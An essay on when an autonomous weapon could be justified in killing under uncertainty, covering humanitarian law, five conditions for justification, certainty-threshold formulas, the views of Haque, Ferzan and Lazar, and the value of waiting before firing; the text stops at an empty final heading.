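# When could an autonomous system be justified in using lethal force under uncertainty?

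## What has to be true before a machine may kill?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person activates it, identifies, selects and applies force to targets without a human operator intervening. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists what the weapon's sensors measure: heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound and electromagnetic signals. The weapon strikes when these readings match a target profile, the set of readings that its makers or users have set it to treat as a target, such as the infrared signature and speed of a certain type of military vehicle. The user therefore knows what kind of thing the weapon will strike, but usually doesn't know which particular object or person it will strike, or exactly when and where.

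This definition is broad, and it doesn't require artificial intelligence. Lundgren and Wood (2026) call it the standard view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch all hold some version of it, and the text that government experts agreed in 2026 largely follows it. Narrower definitions tend to settle the argument in advance. Britain's Ministry of Defence once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which let it say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and planned none. The scholars Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard count a weapon as autonomous only if it can change its own internal states and perhaps its own rules. Lundgren and Wood reply that any weapon that met this definition would be illegal from the start, because nobody could test it well enough to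 field it lawfully.

They also criticize the standard view because, taken literally, it covers a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them propaganda. They propose keeping a broad definition and then specifying, for each system, which functions run without a person and whether the weapon targets people or equipment. This is sensible for the moral question too, because the weapons range from buried mines to armed drones, and a judgment about one may not apply to the other.

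### Old machines and newer ones

Weapons that fire in response to what they sense have existed for a long time. The landmine is the crudest, since a certain weight on a plate may be all it takes to set it off. Warships have carried automatic close-in guns since the 1970s. The best known, the American Phalanx, uses radar to find incoming missiles and aircraft, and shoots at those that meet the crew's criteria in the last seconds before they hit. On land, the American Patriot air defence system has a mode in which its computer launches interceptors at incoming missiles unless the crew stops it. Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

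The SGR-A1 is different because it watches for people. Samsung Techwin and Korea University built this sentry gun for the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas, and had prototypes by 2006. It has a thermal camera, a laser rangefinder and a machine gun, and it treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy. When it detects a person, it demands an access code and checks the reply by voice recognition. Without the right code, it can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use the gun. Sources disagree about whether it can fire the gun on its own. Researchers at California Polytechnic State University described a fully automatic firing mode in 2008, but a company spokesman denied in 2010 that the sentry had this capability. Either way, it does not try to distinguish a soldier from a defector, because its design assumes that nobody harmless would be in the zone.

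Most existing systems similarly depend on their surroundings. According to the ICRC, militaries typically aim autonomous weapons at missiles, radars and warships, and mostly use them where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many stay in one place, and an operator supervises nearly all of them in real time. Mines are a major exception. Armies scattered them with far fewer limits, and the harm to civilians led many states to ban anti-personnel mines by treaty in 1997.

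Machines that search a wide area for varied targets are newer. The ICRC points to swarms and to loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find something to strike. A senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry claimed in June 2026 that ten drones working without human oversight had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, but no proof has appeared so far. Such a drone may be only a modest technical step from a ship's gun, but the moral difference is large because the drone encounters many more things that could match its target profile by mistake. A merchant ship is unlikely to set off a weapon that detects the sound of one type of military submarine. But the ICRC warns that a weapon that targets the utility trucks enemy soldiers have borrowed may well strike the same model of truck with a fleeing family inside.

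### One engagement, from activation to firing

Suppose a frigate enters waters where an attack is likely. During activation, the captain orders the close-in gun into automatic mode, and an operator sets the sector it covers and the speed and heading that make an approaching object count as a threat. Some time later, the radar detects a small object nine kilometres away. During classification, the computer joins successive radar returns into a track, works out the object's speed and course, and compares them with the target profile. If they match, the system treats the object as a target. The mount swings round and the gun fires once the object comes within range, while the radar follows the result so that the gun can correct its aim or stop.

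Military planners break the same chain into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Lundgren and Wood stress that a machine can do some of these tasks alone and leave others to people. They are much less troubled by a system that tracks a target a person has picked out than by one that finds targets itself.

People might leave the whole chain to a machine because there is so little time to respond. As an illustration, a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers those nine kilometres in thirty seconds. If the gun can hit only within 1,500 metres, it has five seconds to shoot the missile down.

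A human can intervene at several points in this chain. If the gun waits for someone to approve the target after classification, a human is "in the loop", and by the definition above the weapon is not autonomous. If it fires by itself while an operator watches and can call it off, the human is "on the loop". "Out of the loop" means that nobody intervenes once the system is running. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on military AI, treats the difference between the last two arrangements as one of degree, and the frigate example supports this view. The operator has at most thirty seconds to veto the shot, and the veto is useful only if the operator already has a reason to doubt the track.

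The decisions that allow more thought come earlier. Engineers and officers write the target profile, and a commander chooses where to activate the weapon and for how long. The ICRC insists that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, whatever the weapon's defenders say about machines "deciding". If that is right, this section's heading is shorthand for asking what justifies a person's choice to switch on a weapon that will fire at whatever matches its profile, and the justification has to cover every shot that follows.

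### What the law asks

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the legal name for the law of armed conflict, bear on every attack.

The principle of distinction requires fighters to attack only combatants and military objects, and to spare civilians taking no direct part in the fighting and soldiers who have surrendered or lie wounded. If it is unclear whether a person is a civilian, the law presumes they are.

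Proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Attackers must make this comparison before attacking, based on what they can reasonably foresee.

Under the principle of precautions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected, and warn civilians where circumstances permit.

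All of these duties fall on people, and an autonomous weapon changes when people can carry them out. Since nobody steps in between activation and firing, the ICRC concludes that the user must assess in advance all the strikes the system could make, over the whole area and the whole period, and must allow for foreseeable changes. The frigate's captain can perhaps do this for an hour on an empty sea, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it for a drone that searches a town all afternoon. The ICRC gives the example of two soldiers, one laying down his rifle to surrender and the other about to shoulder his and attack. Their movements may look much alike to a sensor, but shooting the one who is surrendering is a crime.

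On the usual reading, the law of war does not require that killing an enemy combatant be a last resort, whereas human rights law, which governs policing, does require this of lethal force. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC notes that the police may use force only when absolutely necessary, and argues that autonomous weapons aimed at people would probably fail that test. A moral argument for lethal force has to address whether killing is the last resort, at least when the target may not be a combatant.

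### Right by the facts, justified by the evidence

A guard stands at the gate of a public building at night. A man walks up, draws a pistol and points it at a visitor. The guard shoots him dead. The pistol turns out to be a toy, but nobody could have told the difference from where the guard stood.

Judged by the facts, the guard did something terrible. The visitor was in no danger, and the dead man posed no threat that could have made him liable to be killed, meaning that he would have lost his moral claim against being killed. Philosophers call such an act wrong in the fact-relative sense. It may not have been wrong in the evidence-relative sense, because a careful and decent person with the same evidence might have done the same. An act can also be wrong only in the evidence-relative sense. If a guard shoots a stranger out of spite and later learns that the stranger was about to set off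 a bomb, he has prevented a massacre, but nothing he knew when he fired could justify the shooting.

Anyone who must act under uncertainty can follow only the evidence, and the law of war accepts this by using the terms "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage. We should therefore test the claim that the evidence could justify an autonomous system in using lethal force. No one can guarantee that the system's decisions will always be right given the actual facts, and the guard isn't held to that standard either.

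The standard does not excuse avoidable ignorance. A guard who left his glasses at home and shot someone holding a toy pistol cannot plead that it looked real, because he is to blame for how poorly he saw. Likewise, a military that fields a poor sensor cannot excuse a killing by saying that the readings matched the target profile. An autonomous weapon also separates observation from judgment. The guard does both himself, but the person who decides to use the weapon does so earlier, perhaps hours earlier, based on what she knows about the place and how often the system errs. Only a program receives the sensor readings from the encounter, so she has evidence about that kind of situation but none about the particular man who may be killed.

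### The argument in five conditions

The case for letting such a system kill can now take a form that is open to testing. A person is justified in activating an autonomous weapon, and in leaving it to fire, if five things are true:

1. Necessity: firing is better than every available alternative, including waiting and doing nothing.
2. Certainty: the evidence for a genuine threat reaches the level that killing requires.
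3. Integrity: nobody can deceive or forge the sensors, data links and firing commands cheaply enough to matter.
4. Control: people set the limits of the system's action, can foresee its effects and can stop it.
5. Accountability: identifiable people or institutions answer for a wrongful killing.

The guard's case shows what each condition is for. If he could have pulled the visitor behind a wall, his shot was unnecessary, however real the pistol looked. If he saw only a dark shape in a hand, he knew too little. Integrity matters because an enemy of the dead man might have handed him the replica and told him it was part of a film. A trick that works on a weapon's software may work on every copy of it, not just on one guard on one night. Control concerns the people who posted the guard, told him when he might shoot and could order him to stand down. Accountability concerns who will answer for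 the death. Unlike the other conditions, it has no bearing on whether the guard was right to shoot. It belongs on the list because, as *Warfare* reports, critics fear that if nobody can be guilty of what a weapon does, criminal law would not restrain the people who use it.

A defender needs all five conditions because none can stand in for another. Perfect identification does not help if the threat could have been avoided, and an excellent chain of command does not help if the enemy controls the radar picture. Even high confidence in each condition leaves considerable doubt that all five hold. If a defender were 90 per cent sure of each and the conditions were independent, the chance that all five hold would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. They are not independent, because accepting false signals as genuine undermines both integrity and certainty. Depending on how the conditions are linked,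 the chance could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent.

A critic can defeat the justification by showing that just one condition is not met. Some other argument might still support the killing, but killing a person is wrong unless something justifies it, so the default is to hold fire. Instead of showing that every condition is met, defenders can argue that one is too demanding. They might say, for example, that a shot that saves a ship's crew is justified even if no one could later stand trial for a mistake.

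The advantage shifts from the critic to the defender when the claim is general. The conditions apply to a particular weapon in a particular place for a particular time, so showing that a sentry gun cannot recognise a defector does not count against the frigate. To use these conditions to condemn every autonomous weapon, the critic must find one that fails in every use, while a defender needs only one good example to show that autonomous force is sometimes justified. The conditions can also conflict. Allowing more time for a human veto improves control, but on the frigate it would use up the few seconds available to respond, and that shortage of time is what made automatic fire necessary.

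Some critics would reject the argument even if all five conditions held, because they believe that being killed by a machine violates a person's dignity, no matter how good the sensors or how firm the chain of command.

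## How sure must the system be that its target may be killed?

The certainty condition requires evidence strong enough to justify killing, but it doesn't specify how strong that is. People who fire weapons themselves mostly judge this by feel. An engineer writing firing software has to set the standard in advance, usually as a number. The natural choice is the certainty threshold, the lowest probability of a genuine threat at which the weapon may fire.

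### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability, on the available evidence, that the target is a genuine threat and therefore liable to be killed. The weapon can go wrong in two ways. If it shoots someone who poses no threat, it does a harm W by killing a person who is not liable to be killed. If it holds fire against a real threat, the threat does a harm S, which shooting would have prevented with probability q. Finally, let k be how much worse it is to kill than to let die, so that k is 1 for someone who sees no difference and 10 for someone who would let up to ten people die rather than kill one.

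The expected moral cost of firing is (1 − p)kW, and the expected cost of holding fire is pqS. Firing is the better choice when

pqS > (1 − p)kW

and collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

p* = kW / (kW + qS)

The following three cases show how much the required certainty can vary. All of them assume that the shot is sure to end the threat, so q = 1.

| Stakes | k | p* | Innocent people among 100 shot exactly at the threshold |
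|---|---|---|---|
| S = W | 1 | 0.50 | 50 |
| S = W | 10 | 0.91 | 9 |
| S = 100W | 10 | 0.09 | 91 |

When the stakes are equal and killing is no worse than letting die, the system need only be more than 50 per cent sure that its target may be killed. If killing is ten times worse (k = 10), the threshold rises to about 0.91, close to the standard of a criminal court. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, and a court that took his ratio literally would convict at the same threshold. *Punishment and Moral Risk* (2018) suggests that proof beyond a reasonable doubt may require 90, 95 or 99 per cent confidence. At equal stakes, those figures correspond to k values of 9, 19 and 99, so two officers who both say they need to be "very sure" may differ elevenfold over how much worse it is to kill than to let die.

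The system needs stronger evidence when its shot is less likely to end the threat. If the shot has only a 50% chance of doing so, the threshold in the second case rises from 0.91 to 0.95. A shot that misses altogether leaves the target unharmed, innocent or guilty, so q is best read as the chance that a hit ends the threat.

The same weapon can need different thresholds in different places. Suppose a missile would kill 20 of the crew on the frigate with the automatic gun. Where the radar might mistake only a two-seat aircraft for a missile, the threshold with k at 10 is 20/(20 + 20), or 0.50. Where it might mistake an airliner with 200 people on board for a missile, the threshold is 2,000/(2,000 + 20), or 0.99, so the captain needs much stronger evidence before she leaves the gun in automatic mode.

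Two simplifications in the formula favour firing. It gives no weight to the death of a liable attacker, and it considers only a choice between firing now and never firing, which leaves out the value of waiting for a better look. It also takes p as given, although estimating p may be the hardest part.

### A large enough disaster

In the third case, the weapon fires at someone who is ten times more likely to be innocent than guilty, even though k is still 10, because the threatened harm is large enough to outweigh everything else. If S is a thousand times W, the threshold falls to about 0.01. If S is a million times W, it falls to one in a hundred thousand, and almost any evidence, however weak, would meet it.

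This is dangerous because S is an estimate, and the people who make it are usually the ones who want permission to fire. It is easier for them to describe a worse disaster than to get better evidence about a particular target, which is sometimes impossible. A government that says only its sentries can save a city from destruction has lowered the threshold without learning anything about the person at the fence.

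Part of the remedy is to include in W all the harm a mistaken shot could do. That may be far more than one death, since a battery that destroys a neighbour's patrol aircraft can start the war it was supposed to prevent. Suppose one innocent death counts as 1, the threatened catastrophe counts as 100, and a mistaken shot has a one in ten chance of starting a catastrophe of the same size. W is then 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11, and the threshold rises from 0.09 to 110/210, or 0.52. If a mistaken shot were certain to start such a catastrophe, the threshold would be 0.91 again.

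This correction also limits the effect of exaggerating the catastrophe. As long as the chance of starting it stays at one in ten, the threshold never drops below 0.50, however large the catastrophe is, because every increase in S now increases W too. This result depends on treating the deaths in the resulting war as killings by whoever fired first. If the extra weight applies only to the person shot, the threshold is about 0.17.

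The correction makes no difference when a mistaken killing would have no wider consequences. Suppose an autonomous gun guards a dam above a town. A man climbs the fence at night, and there is a small chance that he is carrying explosives. If he is only a drunk, killing him would not start a war, so W is one life and S is the town. Under the formula, very little evidence is enough to justify shooting him. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to add something to the formula or change its inputs, and philosophers have tried both.

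### Haque's floor and Ferzan's reply

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, asks how certain a soldier must be that someone is a combatant before attacking. He finds that leading states and scholars have adopted what he calls the Balancing Approach, in which the required certainty varies with the balance of military and humanitarian considerations. He objects that this approach ignores two moral asymmetries, one between killing and letting die and the other between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally. He argues that it would therefore sometimes let soldiers intentionally kill people who are almost certainly civilians.

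The man at the dam is such a case. A higher k is not enough to save him, because a large enough S will outweigh any finite weight placed on killing. Haque therefore adds a minimum that applies however large the military gain. A soldier may not intentionally kill someone she believes to be a civilian, or someone she does not reasonably believe to be a combatant. Above that minimum, the certainty required varies with the costs of error, and killing still counts for more than letting die. In terms of the formula, the weapon's certainty must reach p* or the minimum, whichever is higher.

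Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, describe Haque's later account of reasonable belief. The evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he is not, so the minimum probability is somewhere above 0.50. The evidence must also be weighty or reliable enough to justify forming a belief rather than suspending judgment. They also retell his example of a soldier who sees three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat, she needs Haque's highest grade of certainty that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack about three people, a middle grade is enough, and if they are about to attack a much larger group, she needs only the minimum.

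Haque also says that soldiers who cannot reach the required certainty from where they stand must accept as much risk to themselves as it takes to reach it, or hold fire. A remotely placed sentry gun has no life to risk, so it is harder for its owners to argue that getting a better look was too dangerous, unless people behind the gun would bear the danger.

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the man at the dam is about to drown a thousand people. If the floor forbids shooting him, following it means accepting an expected loss of 400 lives to avoid a 60 per cent chance of killing one innocent man. Some people will accept that because they believe a soldier must not set out to kill a person she thinks is probably harmless. The floor is much easier to accept when the figure of a thousand is only an official's guess.

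Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, agrees that there should be a floor but argues that basing it on beliefs raises conceptual and practical problems. She would instead require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the target is more likely than not to be a combatant. She also rejects the extra weight Haque gives to killing above the floor, which she calls double-counting. She argues that if the floor exists because killing is worse than letting die, raising the bar again for that reason counts it twice. Even if it isn't double-counting, she gives the difference between killing and letting die little weight where combatants have special duties to protect one another.

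Her test suits a machine better, because an engineer can ask what the sensor readings support without first deciding whether a computer has beliefs. It is also lenient. At equal stakes it matches the first row of the table, and a weapon that fired whenever the odds were slightly better than even could kill nearly one innocent person for every real attacker. The double-counting charge also seems weaker than it first did. A floor can rule out killing on poor evidence, whatever the stakes, while k determines how to compare the stakes once the evidence is good enough, so a person could want both.

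### Lazar's case against special thresholds

Seth Lazar and Haque are both deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome. In *In dubious battle* (2018), Lazar considers borrowing "beyond a reasonable doubt" from criminal law as a threshold for killing, and concludes that this faces insurmountable obstacles. He would fit deontological ethics into decision theory, which weights the stakes in each possibility by its probability.

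Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, gives two arguments against attaching special importance to any particular probability. The first is that whether an outcome falls below a threshold depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose a firefighter planning a controlled burn may ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.01. Bad weather is too likely to ignore, but she can divide it into a slightly stronger wind from the west, a slightly stronger wind from the north and so on, until each outcome has a probability below 0.01 and she may ignore them all.

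Programmers can make a version of this mistake without noticing. An image classifier might give a figure in a field a probability of 0.4 of being a fighter and 0.2 each of being a farmer, a herder or a refugee. "Fighter" is then the most probable label, even though the person is probably innocent. This point has limited force against Haque or Ferzan, however, because they divide the possibilities into combatant and civilian. The law uses the same division, and no one may change it to suit a weapon.

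His second argument is more general. A decision depends on a probability multiplied by a value, so changing the value could produce any verdict that someone reaches by treating certain probabilities as special. Lazar thinks adjustments usually belong in the value, because the reasons for them are moral and have nothing to do with likelihood. If shooting a probable civilian seems especially bad, we should include that badness in W.

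Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, compares two versions of a case in which Allie demolishes a building for commercial reasons and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In the first, the building had been checked and the chance that anyone was there was 0.01. In the second, she could hear a voice, perhaps from a television, and the chance was 0.8. The usual view is that Allie is more to blame in the second version but that what she did to Bruce was equally bad in both. Lazar argues that the second killing is itself a worse wrong.

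He gives two reasons. The first is disrespect, which he infers from Allie's choice. If she goes ahead at a 0.8 risk of killing an innocent person, she treats avoiding that death as worth no more than 1.25 times her profit, whereas at a 0.01 risk she could value it at up to 100 times her profit. The second is security. People are secure when their safety doesn't depend on luck, and someone willing to take a 0.8 risk would kill Bruce in many more possible situations than someone who accepts no more than 0.01.

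Lazar extends the argument to doubts about guilt. Allie sees a man who seems to be aiming a rifle at a crowd but is actually holding a camera with a long lens. Killing him is a more serious wrong if she thought there was only a 0.2 chance that he was the sniper than if she had good reason to put the chance at 0.99. For intentional killing, Lazar argues, the wrong grows faster and faster as the victim's innocence becomes more likely.

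If Lazar is right, W isn't a constant. Suppose the harm rises linearly from W, when the target is almost certainly guilty, to ten times W, when he is certainly innocent. With k still at 10, the threshold in the table's second case rises only from 0.91 to 0.94, but in the third it rises from 0.09 to 0.39. Lazar's claim has most effect where the formula was most permissive, so it gives the man at the dam some of the protection that Haque wanted from a floor. It can't give him all of it, because a large enough S still lowers the threshold below any floor. Lazar also suggests in *Duty and Doubt* that we should be more averse to risk when the worst outcome is very bad, but at the dam, where the worst outcome is the loss of the town, that could support either killing the man or sparing him.

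The security argument fits autonomous weapons unusually well because someone has written down what the weapon is disposed to do. With Allie, we have to infer what she would be willing to do in other situations, and Lazar is unsure whether her hidden dispositions count or only what she commits herself to by acting. A threshold of 0.60 is a standing instruction to kill anyone, in any encounter, whose readings score 0.60 or more. At equal stakes, it implies that whoever set it thinks killing is only one and a half times as bad as letting die.

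### How much doubt the law allows

The legal presumption of civilian status comes from Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 52 extends the presumption to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Article 57 requires attackers to verify their targets.

Taken literally, "in case of doubt" would require certainty, a threshold of 1, so nobody could ever shoot. Schmitt and Schauss reply that states have never fought that way, so the question is how much doubt is too much. The Protocol's drafters did not settle this. They rejected an Australian proposal to presume that a person is a civilian until his status is otherwise established. They also rejected a Belgian and British proposal to presume it until there were reasonable grounds to think he was about to commit a hostile act.

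Later texts don't give a number either. The British military manual protects a person only where there is "substantial doubt", and adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to keep her troops safe. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, the attacker should be as certain as is reasonably achievable, given the intelligence available, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do. A group of experts on air and missile warfare set the threshold at the amount of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back in similar circumstances. There is more agreement that speculation is never enough. The Pentagon's law of war manual accepted this even though its 2016 edition denied that the two articles on doubt bound states outside the treaty.

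Geoffrey Corn has proposed fixed grades of certainty, borrowed from the standards that American courts apply to police searches. Reasonable suspicion would be enough for ordinary enemy soldiers and equipment, especially in a conventional battle. Objects that are normally civilian would require probable cause, and civilians taking part in the fighting would require a preponderance of the evidence. Unconventional targets far from any battlefield would require something like clear and convincing proof. A programmer could turn this into a lookup table more easily than any other proposal here, but would still have to decide what probability each grade stands for.

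Schmitt and Schauss think that grades and single thresholds both misdescribe targeting, and that an attacker may tolerate more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. In their inequality, the value of the desired effect times the probability of achieving it must exceed the value of the unintended harm times its probability. The probability of achieving the effect combines three others: that the attacker has identified the target correctly, that the attack kills the target, and that the death brings about the desired effect. If the target is an insurgent commander in a building, live video of him walking in raises the first probability, and the second may be higher if the building is wooden. The third is low if a capable deputy would replace him at once.

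When the target is a person, the chance that the attack kills him is the same whether he is the commander or a civilian, so it cancels from both sides and leaves the formula for p* with k equal to 1. The disagreement with Haque is therefore about the value of k. Schmitt and Schauss decline to give killing any extra weight because, they argue, Haque imports ideas from outside the law. With k at 1 and stakes of a hundred to one, the formula alone would permit an attack on someone who is 99 per cent likely to be a civilian. They would deny that their view licenses this. They warn repeatedly against using the formula mechanically, since nobody can put an exact value on the effect of an attack, and the rule against speculation would presumably rule out the extreme cases. But an autonomous weapon applies any formula mechanically, so their warning is a reason not to let one use this formula to decide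 whom to attack.

The United States has added two phrases that sound more exact. At the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the US military required "positive identification", which it defined as "reasonable certainty" that a proposed target was a legitimate military target. In 2013 the White House set a stricter standard for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, requiring "near certainty" both about the target and, separately, that the strike would not kill or injure non-combatants.

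Neither phrase specifies a numerical probability. Schmitt and Schauss regard the 2013 standard as policy, and say that rules of engagement sometimes use positive identification to require more than the law does, so a state could relax either without changing its legal obligations. The 2013 standard also shows that a system may need to estimate more than one probability, since it could assign a 99 per cent probability to a car belonging to an enemy commander and have no information about who is in the back seat.

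### Putting the number into software

It is easy to program a weapon to hold fire below a certain score. A written threshold stays the same when the operator is frightened, and inspectors can read it and ask the people who set it to defend it. Lazar notes that artificial agents can process more information than people can, at least in a narrow field, and that fear and panic don't blind them. He also worries that such agents will just add up outcomes if nobody works out how duties apply under uncertainty. But his theory aims to identify which acts are permissible and why, and he doesn't offer it as a procedure for making decisions in the field.

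A fixed confidence threshold ignores the stakes. In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), written for the Lieber Institute, the lawyer Charles Trumbull imagines a loitering drone that correctly recognises 99 per cent of enemy armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. On a weekday morning that seems intolerable. At night the buses are empty and parked, and the commander can tell the drone to stay 500 feet away from every school. The drone recognises vehicles no better than before, but W has fallen from the deaths of a busload of children to the loss of an empty bus, so a threshold that was reckless in the morning may be acceptable at night. Trumbull therefore proposes letting commanders adjust where and when the weapon operates and how large a warhead it uses. Engineers could instead have the software calculate p*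 afresh for each encounter, but someone would still have to judge what numbers to give W and S.

A score also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. A reading of 0.95 can rest on a single camera, or on a camera, a radar and a human observer. Haque's second requirement, that the evidence be weighty enough to justify any belief at all, addresses this difference. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a drone that normally confirms a target with its own image recognition, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses contact and has only its own camera, she suggests, it may have to abandon the mission. Designers could add a test for the weight of evidence alongside the score threshold.

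Devitt raises a subtler problem, which is that a belief can be right by luck. A soldier in a tank sees civilians on a video feed, in front of the building she is about to shell. An enemy has faked the feed, but by coincidence there really are civilians there. Her belief is true and well grounded, because the feed had always been reliable, yet most philosophers would deny that she knows it. The philosopher Robert Nozick's explanation is that her belief doesn't track the facts, since she would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. We can also ask whether a weapon would still have reported a threat if there had been none. Neither a high score on one occasion nor a correct hit shows that it wouldn't have.

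The formula also sets a threshold, p*, above which firing is permissible, but a program that fires whenever p exceeds p* makes firing mandatory. Lazar distinguishes the two, since on his account a reason can be strong enough to justify an act without making it wrong to refrain. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former American soldier, whose sniper team in Afghanistan noticed a little girl herding goats in a circle around them and reporting their position to the Taliban by radio. The evidence that she was helping the enemy was strong, and a weapon with a rule for targeting enemy scouts might have lawfully shot her. Scharre and his comrades did not target her. An engineer who has heard the story can write an exception for children, if the sensors can recognise them, but the soldiers spared the girl without anyone having planned for such a case.

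## When is holding fire safer than shooting?

Firing can be wrong even when a weapon meets the certainty threshold. The threshold is based on comparing shooting now with never shooting, but there are usually other options, such as looking again, sounding an alarm, locking a door or moving the people in danger. The necessity condition requires firing to be better than all of these. How strict that requirement is in law depends on whether the weapon is used for policing or war.

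### Police work and war

Under principles that a United Nations congress adopted in 1990, a police officer may shoot to kill only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, gives the examples of a bomber about to detonate his device and a hostage-taker about to kill a captive. The threat has to be imminent, so the officer must honestly believe the hostage-taker is about to fire. The officer must also give a clear warning, unless the warning would put someone in danger.

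Imminence matters mainly as a sign that the alternatives have run out. If a bomber is an hour away from the crowd, the police have an hour in which to arrest him. But a threat can leave no alternatives without being imminent. A kidnapper who plans to kill his captive on Friday poses no imminent threat on Wednesday, yet Wednesday night, while he sleeps, may be her only chance to stop him. A weapon programmed to fire only when an attack is seconds away would therefore be using the wrong test. The decision should depend on how many other ways of preventing the harm remain, and the time left is only a rough guide to that.

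Soldiers may kill with much less justification, and an enemy combatant is a lawful target even while eating or sleeping. The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher write in *Out of the loop* that the law of war has never been about ensuring a "fair fight". It balances the state's interest in winning against its interest in limiting harm, and a drone that bombs a sleeping battalion can comply with the law.

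This looser rule doesn't cover every autonomous weapon. The Geneva Academy notes in *Defending the Boundary* that the law of war would never be the only law that applies to these machines, and often wouldn't be the main one, even though people tend to picture them as weapons of war. For example, guarding a peaceful border with a sentry gun is police work, even if the gun looks military.

In the ethics of war, "last resort" also refers to the rule that a state must exhaust diplomacy before it starts fighting. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022) argue in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum* that this rule tests the political decision to go to war and is a poor test of a weapon. The necessity condition applies to each shot, so even a country fighting a just war can violate it by firing when it did not need to.

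### What a second look is worth

Suppose a sentry system estimates a 0.6 chance that an approaching person is an attacker. Stopping an attacker counts as 10, shooting an innocent person counts as −10 (including any extra weight for killing), and never firing counts as 0. Firing now then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. With these values, firing now is better than never firing whenever the chance of an attacker is above 0.5.

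Now give the system another option. It can wait for a check, perhaps from a different kind of sensor, that is right 95 per cent of the time, and fire only if the check confirms the threat. The delay costs a fifth of the shot's effectiveness, because some attackers will have done their harm by then. Waiting is worth

0.6 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 4.36

which is more than twice as much as firing at once. Over a hundred such encounters, with 60 attackers and 40 innocent people, the results would be:

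| Policy | Attackers stopped | Innocent people shot | Value per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at once | 60 | 40 | 2.00 |
| Check, then fire | 45.6 | 2 | 4.36 |
| Never fire | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting lets about 14 attackers through whom an immediate shot would have stopped, and it spares 38 innocent people.

To see how long the system can afford to wait, let p be the probability of a real threat, r the reliability of the check and d the share of the shot's effectiveness that the delay uses up. S is the value of stopping an attacker and W the cost of killing an innocent person. Waiting beats firing now as long as

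d < (1 − p)W / pS − (1 − r)/r

The first term grows with the odds that the person is innocent, and the second allows for the check's mistakes. In the example they are 0.67 and 0.05, so waiting is better as long as the delay reduces the shot's effectiveness by less than about 61 per cent.

That margin shrinks fast as the initial probability of a threat rises. At p = 0.9, waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the system's effectiveness by less than about 6 per cent. By the same formula, if a check confirms the threat and raises the probability from 0.6 to about 0.97, another check of the same quality isn't worth any delay at equal stakes. But if killing an innocent person is ten times as bad as stopping an attacker is good, shooting immediately at 0.6 would be worse than doing nothing. Even after one confirmation, the system should then accept a further loss of up to 30 per cent of its effectiveness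 to check again.

The calculations hold only if the check's errors are independent of the first sensor's. A camera that mistook a long lens for a rifle will probably make the same mistake a second later, so checking with it again is much less useful than checking with a radar or a person.

### A missile and a man at a fence

The frigate's crew can check the track for the first twenty-five seconds without reducing their chance of stopping the missile, because it is still out of the gun's range. Suppose that each second of delay in the remaining five removes a fifth of the gun's initial chance of stopping it. If the crew were only 60 per cent sure of the track, a three-second check would just be worth making, but a four-second check would not. If they were 90 per cent sure, even a one-second check would take too long.

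Destroying a missile also kills no one, so the crew can use decoys and the gun at the same time instead of saving the gun for when the decoys fail. The moral risk is that the track is really an aircraft with people aboard. The time to settle that is during the twenty-five spare seconds, or before anyone switches the gun to automatic.

A man walking towards a fence from 200 metres away takes more than two minutes to reach it. The system loses almost nothing by spending ten seconds looking through another sensor, since a gun that can kill him at 200 metres can also kill him at 185. Meanwhile someone can turn on a floodlight, speak to him through a loudspeaker, lock the inner door or send a guard. Unlike another sensor, a warning gives a harmless person the chance to stop, which changes what the system has to judge. It is still far from a perfect test, because a harmless person may be deaf,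 not speak the language, or run because he is frightened.

Shooting someone at a fence can pass the test. A man kneeling 100 metres away with a rocket launcher on his shoulder leaves as little time as the missile does, and so does a truck accelerating towards the gate. But a row of concrete bollards would stop the truck without killing the driver. If a state installs an automatic gun instead of bollards and then argues that there was no time, the state itself created the need to shoot. Whether a shot was necessary therefore depends partly on what the gun's owners could have built or bought years earlier.

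### Wood's case against lethal machines

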